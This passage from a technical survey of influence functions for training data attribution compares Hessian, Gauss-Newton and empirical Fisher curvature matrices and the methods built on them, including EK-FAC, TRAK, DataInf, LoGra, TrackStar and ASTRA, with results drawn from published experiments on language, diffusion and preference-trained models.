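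Useful splits lie between these extremes. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues point out in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) that the general definition allows more than one matrix, and that any split is valid if $h$ is convex. If $h is not convex, the matrix still equals the Hessian when $f$ is linear, but it may have negative eigenvalues, so a little damping may not make it safe to invert.

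Four cuts of the early-stopped two-weight network, with damping of 0.2, give these scores for the training example's influence on its own loss:

| What counts as the network | Curvature matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hessian | 0.52 |
| Everything up to the output | Usual Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.21 |
| Everything up to $e^{-\ell}$ | Empirical Fisher | 0.57 |
| Everything | Zero | 1.30 |

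The cut also changes the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because its first penalty is the Bregman divergence of $h$. With everything in the network, the divergence is zero and only the penalty on parameter changes remains, so the score is gradient similarity divided by the damping. With the cut at $e^{-\ell}$, the outer function is $-\log$. If an example's loss changes by $c$, its divergence is

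$$e^{-c} - 1 + c \;\approx\; \tfrac12 c^2.$$

The empirical Fisher therefore has its own PBRF, which penalises changes in each training example's loss rather than changes in the whole prediction, as the usual PBRF does. Under this version, a classifier can move probability between wrong classes without penalty as long as the probability of the training label stays the same.

### One prediction per token

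A language model reads a sequence of $T$ tokens and, at each position, predicts the next token with a softmax. The loss on the sequence is the sum of the $T$ cross-entropies. If the cut comes before the softmaxes, each term of the loss depends on the outputs at one position only, so the output Hessian has no entries that link different positions. One sequence then contributes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_t) - p_t\,p_t^\top\big)J_t$$

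to $G$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the outputs at position $t$ and $p_t$ is the predicted distribution there.

The true Fisher gives the same sum. Feed in the real text, draw a label at each position from $p_t$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of that position's loss with the drawn label. The draws are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)^\top\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,g_t^\top\big] + \sum_{s\neq t}\mathbb{E}[g_s]\,\mathbb{E}[g_t]^\top.$$

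Each $g_t$ averages to zero, which removes the second sum.

A drawn label usually differs from the token that the model reads next. Grosse and colleagues explain that this is the correct way to sample when approximating $G$, though they acknowledge that it looks odd. They distinguish this conditional Fisher from the Fisher of the model as a distribution over whole texts, for which each drawn token would become part of the input for the next prediction. The terms between positions would still average to zero, but the average would be over text generated by the model instead of the training text.

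Grosse and colleagues also warn that the loss must be summed over tokens, not averaged. Dividing the loss by $T$ divides its Hessian by $T$ but divides products of two gradients, and therefore the sampled Fisher, by $T^2$. With sequences of 512 tokens, the sampled Fisher of the mean loss is 512 times smaller than $G$ for the same loss, so the same damping is 512 times larger relative to the Fisher than to $G$.

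The sampled terms are uncorrelated only when grouped by the position of the label. K-FAC instead groups them by the position at which a layer applies its weights, and those terms can be correlated. For example, the gradient from a label drawn at position 50 flows back through attention to the layer's computations at many earlier positions. If a layer's $T$ terms were independent, their sum would have a second moment $T$ times that of one term, and if they were identical, it would be $T^2$ times as large. Grosse and colleagues expect the terms to be nearly independent along directions related to grammatical roles, but to have long-range correlations along directions related to a text's overall topic. They therefore fit the Kronecker factors as if tokens were independent, but then estimate the curvature along each eigenvector from gradients summed over the whole sequence. This corrects the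 curvature along each eigenvector but can still miss cross terms between eigenvectors.

### Whole-sequence gradients with real labels

Many attribution methods store one gradient per training sequence, computed with the real tokens. Multiplying each stored gradient by its transpose gives an empirical Fisher that keeps the cross terms between positions. Suppose a model with a two-token vocabulary gives both tokens probability 0.5 at two positions, and one parameter sets the output at both. Each position has curvature 0.25, and the two add up to a $G$ of 0.5.

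| Real labels at the two positions | Square of the summed gradient | Sum of the two squares |
|---|---|---|
| Same token | 1 | 0.5 |
| Different tokens | 0 | 0.5 |

The sum of squares is right in both cases, while the square of the sum is either twice the correct value or zero. If the same token appeared at all 512 positions, the square of the sum would be 512 times too large, and an undamped influence score along that direction would be 512 times too small. This error is most likely in directions where a document pushes the model the same way throughout, for example towards its language or subject.

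These errors cancel over many documents if the model's next-token probabilities are correct, because the expected gradient at each position, given the preceding text, is then zero. A model trained for about one pass over a huge corpus may come closer to this condition than one fine-tuned for several passes over a small dataset.

Rank is a separate problem. Each sequence contributes only one direction to the whole-sequence matrix, but up to $T$ directions if each token's gradient gets its own outer product. If all the gradients are linearly independent and there is no damping, the whole-sequence matrix gives each of $n$ training sequences a self-influence of $n$. Under the same conditions, the token-by-token matrix gives a sequence of $T$ tokens a self-influence of $nT$, so self-influence ranks sequences only by length. Separating the tokens therefore removes the products between positions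 but keeps the weakness that comes from using training labels.

### Two cuts for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, one adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x$ at a random noise level $t$, and the network predicts the noise from the result, $x_t$. The loss on an image averages the squared error over noise levels and noise draws:

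$$\ell(x,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big\|^2.$$

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare two cuts. The first is at the network's output and gives

$$G_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\big[\,2\,J^\top J\,\big],$$

which does not contain the prediction error. The second is at $e^{-\ell(x,\theta)}$ and gives the empirical Fisher,

$$G_{\text{loss}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla\ell(x,\theta)\,\nabla\ell(x,\theta)^\top\big].$$

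$G_{\text{model}}$ equals the Hessian if the network's output is linear in the parameters. $G_{\text{loss}}$ equals the Hessian only if the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters, which is much less plausible.

A diffusion model has 3,072 outputs even for a 32 × 32 colour image, so computing the full Jacobian takes too long. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead draw targets from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction and compute the loss gradient for each draw with one backward pass. The average outer product of these gradients is proportional to $G_{\text{model}}$, which is a Fisher matrix for the noise predictions but not for the model's distribution over finished images.

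$G_{\text{loss}}$ has the same problem as whole-sequence gradients, because it averages an image's gradient over noise draws before taking the outer product. With 250 draws per image, as used for CIFAR, 249 out of every 250 products pair two different draws. Errors that vary from draw to draw largely cancel in the average, so the matrix loses most of the curvature they should contribute. Each image also contributes only one direction to the matrix.

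Earlier attribution methods for diffusion models, including a version of TRAK, used $G_{\text{loss}}$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared TRAK with EK-FAC applied to $G_{\text{model}}$, using the loss on generated images as the query. CIFAR-2 consists of 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, while CIFAR-10 and ArtBench each have 50,000 training images. The linear datamodelling scores (LDS) were:

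| Method | Damping | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC with $G_{\text{model}}$ | best | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.169 |
| EK-FAC with $G_{\text{model}}$ | default | 0.262 | 0.204 | 0.160 |
| TRAK with $G_{\text{loss}}$ | best | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| TRAK with $G_{\text{loss}}$ | default | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| Retraining one model per subset | none | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

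The last row shows how well one retrained model predicts the average over several training runs. This score is only 0.213 on ArtBench, so noise between runs explains much of the low scores there. EK-FAC depends little on damping, which is a practical advantage because finding the best damping value for TRAK required retraining many models.

The table overstates the effect of the matrix, since TRAK also projects gradients to 32,768 random dimensions and EK-FAC does not. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made a closer comparison on CIFAR-2, using Kronecker factorisations for both matrices. $G_{\text{model}}$ still did better, but they call the difference "relatively small". The factorisation that worked best treats noise draws and positions in the image separately, so it drops the products between them even for $G_{\text{loss}}$, and the two matrices then differ only in their targets. The worst variant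 combined $G_{\text{loss}}$ with a factorisation that averages within each image first, although that kind of factorisation also did worse with $G_{\text{model}}$. TRAK's use of real targets therefore doesn't explain most of its large deficit, and averaging before multiplying probably contributes.

The choice of query had a larger effect than the choice of targets. The gradient of a lower bound on an image's log-probability is the correct one for predicting changes in that bound, but on CIFAR-2 it gave an LDS of 0.136, while the gradient of the ordinary training loss gave 0.271. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that removing data nearly always raised the loss on generated images, whereas influence scores predicted rises and falls about equally often. They do not establish the cause of this mismatch, and a better matrix might not help, since every matrix in the comparison relies on the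 same linear extrapolation.

### A later result in the opposite direction

In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) found that a sampled Gauss-Newton matrix did worse than what they call an empirical Fisher. They removed the 2% of CIFAR-10 images ranked highest for each query, retrained the model, and regenerated the queries from the same initial noise. They measured how reliably these regenerated images differed more from the originals than images regenerated after random removal did. A score of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

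| Version of the method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.835 |
| Sampled Gauss-Newton matrix | 0.792 |
| Gradients keep their original lengths | 0.783 |
| Different noise for query and training image | 0.758 |
| Gradient of the training loss | 0.757 |

This does not directly contradict the earlier comparison, because the "empirical Fisher" here is a different matrix. Liu and colleagues differentiate the sum of the network's outputs instead of the loss, so their matrix contains no training targets or prediction errors. Before normalisation, it is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a model that outputs only that sum and is fitted with squared error. The experiment therefore compares two Gauss-Newton matrices, one that treats the sum as the model's output and one that treats the full image as the output. The first matches the gradients the method multiplies, which may explain its advantage.

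The evidence is also limited, because the difference in score between the matrices is 0.043 and the full method's score has a standard error of 0.027 over six runs. Changing the quantity being differentiated, the noise or the normalisation lowered the score more than changing the matrix did. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that what a method differentiates can matter more than how it approximates curvature.

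*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) needs no parameter-space curvature matrix, because it computes directly how training examples affect the model's denoising function and its samples, without estimating a change in the network's weights.

### Preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people preferred one response, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. It compares the model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ with those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through the margin

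$$\rho = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss is $-\log s$, where $s = 1/(1+e^{-\rho})$ is the sigmoid of the margin.

As a function of the margin, the loss has slope $-(1-s)$ and second derivative $s(1-s)$, which is always positive. Cutting at the margin therefore gives a positive semidefinite matrix,

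$$G_{\text{margin}} = \frac1n\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,\nabla\rho_i\,\nabla\rho_i^\top.$$

The usual cut for language models, at the logits (the outputs that enter the softmax), does not guarantee this. Take a rejected response of one token from a two-token vocabulary, and let $p$ be its probability. The second derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that token's logit is

$$(1-s)\,\beta\,(1-p)\,\big[s\beta(1-p) - p\big].$$

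With $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = p = 0.5$, this is about −0.012. At the same $\beta$ and $s$, the curvature is negative whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.05, because the minus sign in front of the rejected response's log-probability turns the softmax's upward curvature into downward curvature. A program that reuses its pretraining cut for DPO may therefore get a matrix with negative eigenvalues, and the corresponding Bregman divergence can also be negative.

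$G_{\text{margin}}$ is also a true Fisher, with the preference as the label. The model predicts that people prefer $y^+$ with probability $s$, so one can estimate the matrix by sampling which response wins. Sampling new tokens at every position, as in pretraining, gives a different positive semidefinite matrix, which measures changes in the token predictions. The empirical Fisher replaces the weight $s(1-s)$ with $(1-s)^2$. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so every margin is zero, both weights are 0.25 and the two matrices are identical. They diverge as the model learns to rank the pairs, as they do for an ordinary two-class classifier.

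With $G_{\text{margin}}$, the PBRF penalises changes in the predicted preferences, so only damping resists a change that makes both responses in a pair more likely by the same factor. The rank of $G_{\text{margin}}$ is at most the number of preference pairs, so damping supplies the only curvature in most directions of a large model's parameter space. The residual term can also be large. At a margin of zero, $G_{\text{margin}}$ is proportional to $\beta^2$ while the residual term is proportional to $\beta$, so reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the residual term ten times as large relative to $G_{\text{margin}}$.

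Splitting the DPO loss at the preferred response's logits and the rejected response's total log-probability, instead of at the margin, recovers part of the missing curvature. The loss is convex in these quantities together, so the matrix stays positive semidefinite, and it now includes the curvature of the preferred response's softmaxes. Since the loss is convex under either split, convexity alone doesn't determine which matrix to use. Splitting at the margin is reasonable for studying how an example affects the ranking of pairs, but studying its effect on the wording of responses requires a penalty on changes to the token predictions.

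### Graph edits and activation steering

The PBRF can describe changes to the training data other than reweighting an example. To do this, we replace the term $-\epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta)$ in its objective with $-\epsilon\,q(\theta)$, where $q$ is any smooth function. The new term has no curvature at $\epsilon = 0$, so the matrix $G+\lambda I$ stays the same and the parameters move at the rate $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla q$.

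The graph edits of Heo and colleagues are one case, where $q$ is the difference between the training losses on the original and edited graphs. The response therefore favours nearby parameters with a higher training loss on the original graph and a lower one on the edited graph. The Bregman penalty applies only to predictions on the original graph.

Editing a link affects the query directly, even with fixed parameters. Heo and colleagues estimate this direct effect from the query's derivative with respect to the link's entry in the graph's adjacency matrix. This linear estimate may be poor even when $G$ gives an accurate parameter change, because deleting a link moves its entry from 1 to 0 however many nodes there are, while the weight $\epsilon$ moves by only $1/n$, which is small in a large dataset. Running the network on the edited graph would give the direct effect exactly, but would require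 one run per candidate edit.

Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations while it generates text, to push the output towards or away from a concept. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use damped Gauss-Newton scores to weight each example of the concept. Their query compares the log-probabilities of completions with and without the concept, averaged over many prompts. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each example gets a score for every layer. They standardise the scores within each layer and convert them to positive weights, which determine where the steering method moves that layer's activations.

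This applies the PBRF rather than extending it. The PBRF describes how the model would change if its parameters responded to extra weight on an example, whereas steering leaves the parameters unchanged. Dixon and colleagues argue that the inverse matrix favours examples that strengthen the concept without changing the model's other predictions much. Their method steered better than existing methods of the same type in tests on toxicity, truthfulness and inducing chosen concepts. These results support using the scores to select examples, but they don't test whether the scores accurately predict a parameter change. Standardising the scores also discards their original scale.

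## How much do scores change when the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian?

In the small networks where researchers have compared the two matrices directly, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ harms influence scores most early in training and little near convergence. By then, the approximations that make $G$ practical to invert harm the scores more than the replacement does. Evidence from large networks is only indirect, because solvers tend to fail on the raw Hessians of these networks.

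### From the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps

Hong and colleagues trained small digit classifiers without weight decay, using the smooth tanh activation so that the residual term $R$ would be present. They measured the linear datamodelling score (LDS) of influence scores from five matrices: the exact Hessian, $G$, the diagonal blocks of $G$ for each layer, and the EK-FAC and K-FAC approximations to those blocks. EK-FAC is K-FAC with the curvature along each eigenvector re-estimated.

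The LDS generally fell in that order, with the Hessian level with $G$ or slightly ahead. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the four steps contributed these shares of the total fall from the Hessian to K-FAC:

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to $G$ | 71.6% | 19.4% | 5.2% |
| $G$ to its diagonal blocks | 13.1% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Diagonal blocks to EK-FAC | −2.3% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
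| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 17.6% | 24.0% | 39.2% |

The negative entry means the LDS rose slightly at that step. The paper's text calls the first figure a drop of about 71.6 percentage points, but every column adds up to 100, so the figures are shares of a total. The original prints falls as negative numbers when it varies training time or depth, but as positive numbers when it varies width.

A share does not measure how far the LDS fell. The absolute scores, which the paper gives only in its plots, get closer together late in training, so the 5.2% at 1,000 epochs is a small part of a smaller total. For the same reason, the rise from 13% to 47% in the second row does not mean that dropping the blocks between layers became more harmful, and those blocks made up slightly less of $G$ as training went on.

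The other experiments all used 100 epochs. The table shows what share of the fall in LDS, and of the error in the matrix, is due to replacing the Hessian with $G$.

| Depth | Units per layer | Share of LDS fall | Share of matrix error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 16 | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 32 | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 64 | 18.6% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 128 | 14.5% | 9.2% |

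At 100 epochs, the block and Kronecker approximations together therefore caused at least 60% of the fall in every network. $R$ grew relative to the Hessian as networks became deeper, but its share of the fall peaked at a depth of four because the other approximations also became less accurate with depth. $R$ showed no downward trend as networks became wider, although theory predicts that it fades in very wide networks. A width of 128 is probably too small to test this prediction.

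The shares also depend on the order of the steps. A practitioner who plans to discard the blocks between layers needs to know how much worse the diagonal blocks of $G$ are than those of the Hessian, but this experiment does not test the Hessian's diagonal blocks. For an ordinary ReLU network the two would be the same, since the diagonal blocks of $R$ are then zero. Some of the 71.6% may therefore come from curvature between layers that most large-scale methods discard anyway.

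### Why dropping the residual term costs most early

$R$ is large when the loss changes steeply with the network's outputs. Ten epochs on this dataset is only about 500 training steps, so a deep network may still make large errors on many images, and errors of the same kind do not cancel in the average. With more training, these slopes shrink, and so does $R$. Hong and colleagues found that the size of $H-G$ relative to $H$ fell markedly during training and then plateaued.

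The Hessian's success at 10 epochs is still surprising, because negative eigenvalues are most likely in a half-trained network and inverting them gives their directions the wrong sign. The experiment's pseudo-inverse discards only eigenvalues with absolute value below $10^{-4}$, so it keeps negative eigenvalues of larger magnitude. $R$ must therefore have helped more than it hurt in these networks. Keeping $R$'s positive curvature while removing the negative eigenvalues might work better, but none of the five matrices does this.

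The substitution also does far more damage to the LDS than its matrix error suggests. At 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs, it accounts for only 3.5%, 2.6% and 0.04% of that error, which Hong and colleagues define for an approximate matrix $C$ as the average over training gradients $v$ of

$$\frac{\|H C^{-1}v - v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

Overestimates and underestimates of curvature affect this measure very differently. Suppose $C$ has the correct eigenvectors and, along one of them, the true curvature is $h$ and the approximate curvature is $c$. The error in that direction is $(h/c-1)^2$.

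| Approximate curvature | Error | Effect on the direction's contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too large | 0.81 | Ten times too small |
| Right size, wrong sign | 4 | Right size, wrong sign |
| Ten times too small | 81 | Ten times too large |

A few badly underestimated curvatures can therefore make up most of the total, while a curvature with a reversed sign adds little. The Kronecker steps cause most of the error in the matrix, but they don't necessarily cause most of the error in the scores.

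In deeper networks, the eigenvectors that EK-FAC and K-FAC share matched those of the true blocks less well, and re-estimating the curvatures cannot fix this mismatch. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction in their GPT-2-type models. They used compressed gradients and cosine scores, and judged each method by whether it retrieved relevant text. Because of these differences, their result does not contradict the finding on digits, but it is a reason not to assume that the same ranking holds for language models.

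### How the missing damping may favour the Hessian

Hong and colleagues left out damping because it would change the differences they wanted to measure between the matrices. But their cut-off also has effects, and two of them could improve the Hessian's results.

Suppose $G$ has curvature 0.00005 in some direction and $R$ adds 0.001. The Hessian's pseudo-inverse gives this direction a weight of about 950, but the pseudo-inverse of $G$ gives it zero weight because 0.00005 is below the cut-off. With damping of 0.001 and no cut-off, the weights would be about 490 for the Hessian and 950 for $G$, so using $G$ would nearly double the direction's contribution.

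Damping can also make the Hessian's scores worse by nearly cancelling a negative eigenvalue, as in the early-stopped two-weight network. The pseudo-inverse avoids this because it adds nothing to the eigenvalues, and the cut-off keeps every weight below 10,000 in size. The results may therefore overstate how much accuracy someone who uses damping would lose by choosing $G$. Hong and colleagues tried only one cut-off and list sensitivity to this choice as an open question.

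Retraining from scratch on random halves of the data is a fairer target for comparing the two matrices than the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which favours $G$ by construction, because retraining matches neither matrix's derivation. When the Hessian predicts the retraining results better than $G$ does, that is evidence that $R$ carries information about retraining, at least in networks of this size.

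### Refitting after a change of label

Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, measure the contribution of $R$ more cleanly, but for a slightly different problem: predicting how a model's outputs would change if a training label changed and the model were refitted. Their formula has the same form as the influence score and uses the same inverse, but replaces the training gradient with that gradient's derivative with respect to the label.

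The result also applies to removing examples when the model has one output and uses squared error or logistic loss. An example's influence is then its label sensitivity multiplied by its error, so replacing the Hessian with $G$ changes its influence and its label sensitivity by the same factor.

Geertsema and Geertsema trained a tanh network with one hidden layer of 64 units and about 41,000 parameters on 2,000 MNIST images. They trained until the gradient was almost zero, then moved between 1% and 30% of one image's label from its true class to another. After each change, they refitted the network from its trained weights. They made 20 such changes for each of five random seeds, and compared predicted and actual changes in the outputs for 2,000 test images. They ran similar tests on three tabular datasets, with 100 changes per seed.

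The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean change. Each figure is the median over predictions, averaged over seeds.

| Data | Exact Hessian | Damped $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Friedman #1, synthetic regression | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MAGIC, telescope signals | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| HIGGS, particle collisions | 0.99 | 0.96 |

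These differences isolate the effect of $R$ unusually well. The damping equals the weight-decay coefficient, 0.01, which the exact Hessian also contains, so the two matrices differ only by $R$. The solvers' errors were also too small to explain the gap on MNIST.

$R$ was not negligible even at convergence, because weight decay prevented a perfect fit. The MNIST networks gave a training image's true class a median probability of only about 0.92. On the tabular data, the smallest Hessian eigenvalues show how strongly $R$ can act in flat directions. They were 0.00087 for Friedman #1, 0.00011 for MAGIC and 0.000096 for HIGGS, whereas the damped $G$ has curvature of at least 0.01 in every direction. $R$ had therefore cancelled nearly all of the penalty's curvature in the Hessian's flattest direction. $R^2$ nevertheless stayed above 0.9, so most of the tested predictions must have depended little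 on such directions.

An $R^2$ of 0.74 can reflect either a wrong pattern of changes or a wrong scale. Perfectly correlated predictions would get this score if they were all about half the right size. Predictions with the best possible scale would get it if their correlation were 0.86. Geertsema and Geertsema separate these effects for the exact Hessian but not for $G$. If the error is mainly in the scale, it would hardly affect the LDS, which uses only ranks.

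This test favours the Hessian, much as the PBRF favours $G$, because its setup is almost exactly the one that the classical derivation describes. The network starts at a minimum and is refitted on the same objective from the same weights. The drop from 0.92 to 0.74 is therefore good evidence about small changes to a converged model, but weaker evidence about training from scratch.

### Solving the Gauss-Newton system more exactly

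For larger networks, researchers can keep $G$ fixed and ask how much the further approximations cost. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, do this with a solver called ASTRA. To find $x = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ for a query gradient $\nabla f$, it repeats the update

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)x_k - \nabla f\Big].$$

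Here $P$ is the EK-FAC approximation, $\tilde G_k$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data, $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping added to $P$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracketed term measures how far the current answer is from solving the system, and multiplying it by the EK-FAC inverse gives a correction. With $x_0=0$, $\alpha=1$ and equal damping, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later steps remove the error from treating layers separately and from using Kronecker products. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can take thousands.

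Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression networks, image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With the same damping, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings. Its LDS was often around 0.5, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, so this gain may not carry over to transformers.

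These gains could not come from restoring $R$, because Wang and colleagues use $G$ throughout. A user of EK-FAC can therefore often improve the scores considerably without returning to the Hessian. The curvature in $G$ also helps to predict retraining, since solving the system with $G$ more accurately improved the predictions. The experiments include no exact Hessian, so it is still unknown how much of the remaining error comes from dropping $R$.

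A further experiment by Wang and colleagues explains why both the solver and the cut-off matter. They used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to restrict the solution to directions above curvature thresholds from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-5}$. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. As the solver ran for longer, the LDS kept rising after the high-curvature part of the solution had settled. Stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps with step size $\alpha$ adds implicit damping of roughly $1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of 0.1, 100 steps add about 0.1, which is much larger than the curvature in the low-curvature directions and so suppresses their contribution.

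So the directions that a cut-off removes can matter for predicting the results of retraining, which strengthens the concern about Hong and colleagues' threshold. Even a small $R$ can also be large relative to $G$ in these directions. Neither experiment tests both effects together, which would require an exact Hessian and a range of damping values.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions avoid the choice by inverting no matrix at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add noise to further training steps to sample many parameter vectors near the trained one. The samples approximate a distribution with density proportional to

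$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how close they stay to the trained parameters. With the plus sign used here, the score is the covariance of the training example's loss and the query across the samples. If the two rise and fall together, removing the example should raise the query's loss.

Near a minimum with positive curvature, the distribution is roughly Gaussian, and the leading term of the covariance is

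$$\frac1n\,\nabla f^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{n}I\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_m).$$

This is the usual prediction for the effect of removing one example, computed with the exact Hessian and damping of $\gamma/n$. The full covariance also includes effects that no single curvature matrix can represent. An example's influence on its own loss is a variance, so it cannot be negative, whereas a score computed with an indefinite Hessian can be.

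On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, Kreer and colleagues found that this method matched EK-FAC, doing slightly better when they retrained on small subsets and slightly worse on larger ones. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. The method might be expected to do clearly better if dropping $R$ were EK-FAC's main weakness, but we can't isolate the effect of $R$ from this comparison because sampling errors may hide any benefit from including it.

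The method can also be applied at any point in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used it to follow a small network as it learned to tell plants from animals and then mammals from birds. Training on a dog at first helped the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals, but later hindered that learning. Leave-one-out retraining showed the same change of sign. Two comparisons of curvature matrices on the same training data, one at 10 epochs and one at 1,000, may therefore differ partly because the influence itself has changed.

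## Which attribution methods use the empirical Fisher, and how well do they do?

DataInf, LoGra, LoRIF and TrackStar all invert some form of the empirical Fisher. Influence functions with EK-FAC normally use the true Fisher, and TRAK uses a related matrix that gives every example equal weight. In most tests on language models, EK-FAC predicts the effects of retraining better than the methods that use the empirical Fisher. But those methods also compress the gradients, and in one test the gap almost vanished when the compression was lighter. None of these tests keeps the rest of the method fixed and changes only whether the Fisher is computed with labels from the training data or labels sampled from the model.

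### The matrix each method inverts

The name a paper gives a method's matrix is a poor guide to which matrix the method uses. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, say that LoGra, TrackStar and their own method use a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, but their formula sums the outer products of the training-loss gradients, which gives the empirical Fisher times the number of examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, list LoGra as a Fisher method and TrackStar as a Gauss-Newton method. Sindlinger and colleagues, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, call TrackStar's matrix an empirical Fisher.

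| Method | Matrix | Labels | Compression of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | True Fisher, in Kronecker form for each layer | Drawn from the model | None required |
| TRAK | Equal-weight sum of outer products of output gradients | Training label selects the output | Random projection |
| DataInf | Empirical Fisher for each layer, with an approximate inverse | Training labels | None, but usually applied to small adapters |
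| LoGra | Empirical Fisher for each layer | Training labels | Random projection on both sides of each layer |
| LoRIF | LoGra's matrix, cut to its largest directions | Training labels | As LoGra, plus low-rank storage |
| TrackStar | Mixture of the second moments of training and query gradients | Real labels for both | As LoGra |

LoGra multiplies each layer's gradient matrix by a small random matrix on each side and stores the result. LoRIF stores a low-rank version of that result, which takes less space and so allows a larger projection. It also keeps only the largest directions of the empirical Fisher. In the other directions it relies on damping, so its scores there reduce to gradient similarity.

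TrackStar uses the matrix $\alpha \hat F_{\text{query}} + (1-\alpha)\hat F_{\text{train}}$, with $\alpha$ chosen to downweight the 1,000 components in which the query gradients are most dominant. A direction that many queries share can therefore be downweighted even if the training loss is flat along it. This may help retrieval, but it moves the matrix further from the curvature of the training loss.

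Kwon and colleagues introduced DataInf in 2024 for models fine-tuned through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. DataInf replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. Writing $v_i$ for the training gradients in one layer, it uses

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(v_iv_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac1\lambda\Big[I-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lambda+\|v_i\|^2}\Big].$$

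The eigenvalues of the matrix that DataInf subtracts add up to less than 1, so DataInf can reduce the weight of at most one direction per layer by half or more. The exact inverse has no such limit. With 1,000 perpendicular gradients of length 1 and damping of 0.001, the exact inverse halves the weight of all 1,000 directions, whereas DataInf reduces each by about 0.1%. DataInf therefore stays close to gradient similarity unless many training gradients point the same way.

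### One Gram matrix with three sets of weights

For a model with a binary output, the Gauss-Newton matrix, the empirical Fisher and TRAK's matrix differ only in how they weight the training examples. Let $u_i$ be the log-odds that the model gives to example $i$'s training label, and $p_i$ the corresponding probability. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-u_i})$, with slope $-(1-p_i)$ and second derivative $p_i(1-p_i)$. All three matrices then have the form

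$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\nabla u_i\,\nabla u_i^\top,$$

with these weights:

- $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is also the true Fisher;
- $w_i = (1-p_i)^2$, the squared residual, for the empirical Fisher;
- $w_i = 1$ for TRAK, which also leaves out the factor $1/n$.

TRAK's derivation starts from logistic regression, where the Hessian weights each example by $p_i(1-p_i)$, but the final method drops these weights. For a binary output, TRAK's matrix before projection equals, up to a constant, the improved empirical Fisher of Wu and colleagues, which also weights examples equally. With more classes, TRAK still uses the gradient of the training label's log-odds. The improved empirical Fisher then weights the outer product of each such gradient by between one half and 1, so the two matrices remain similar.

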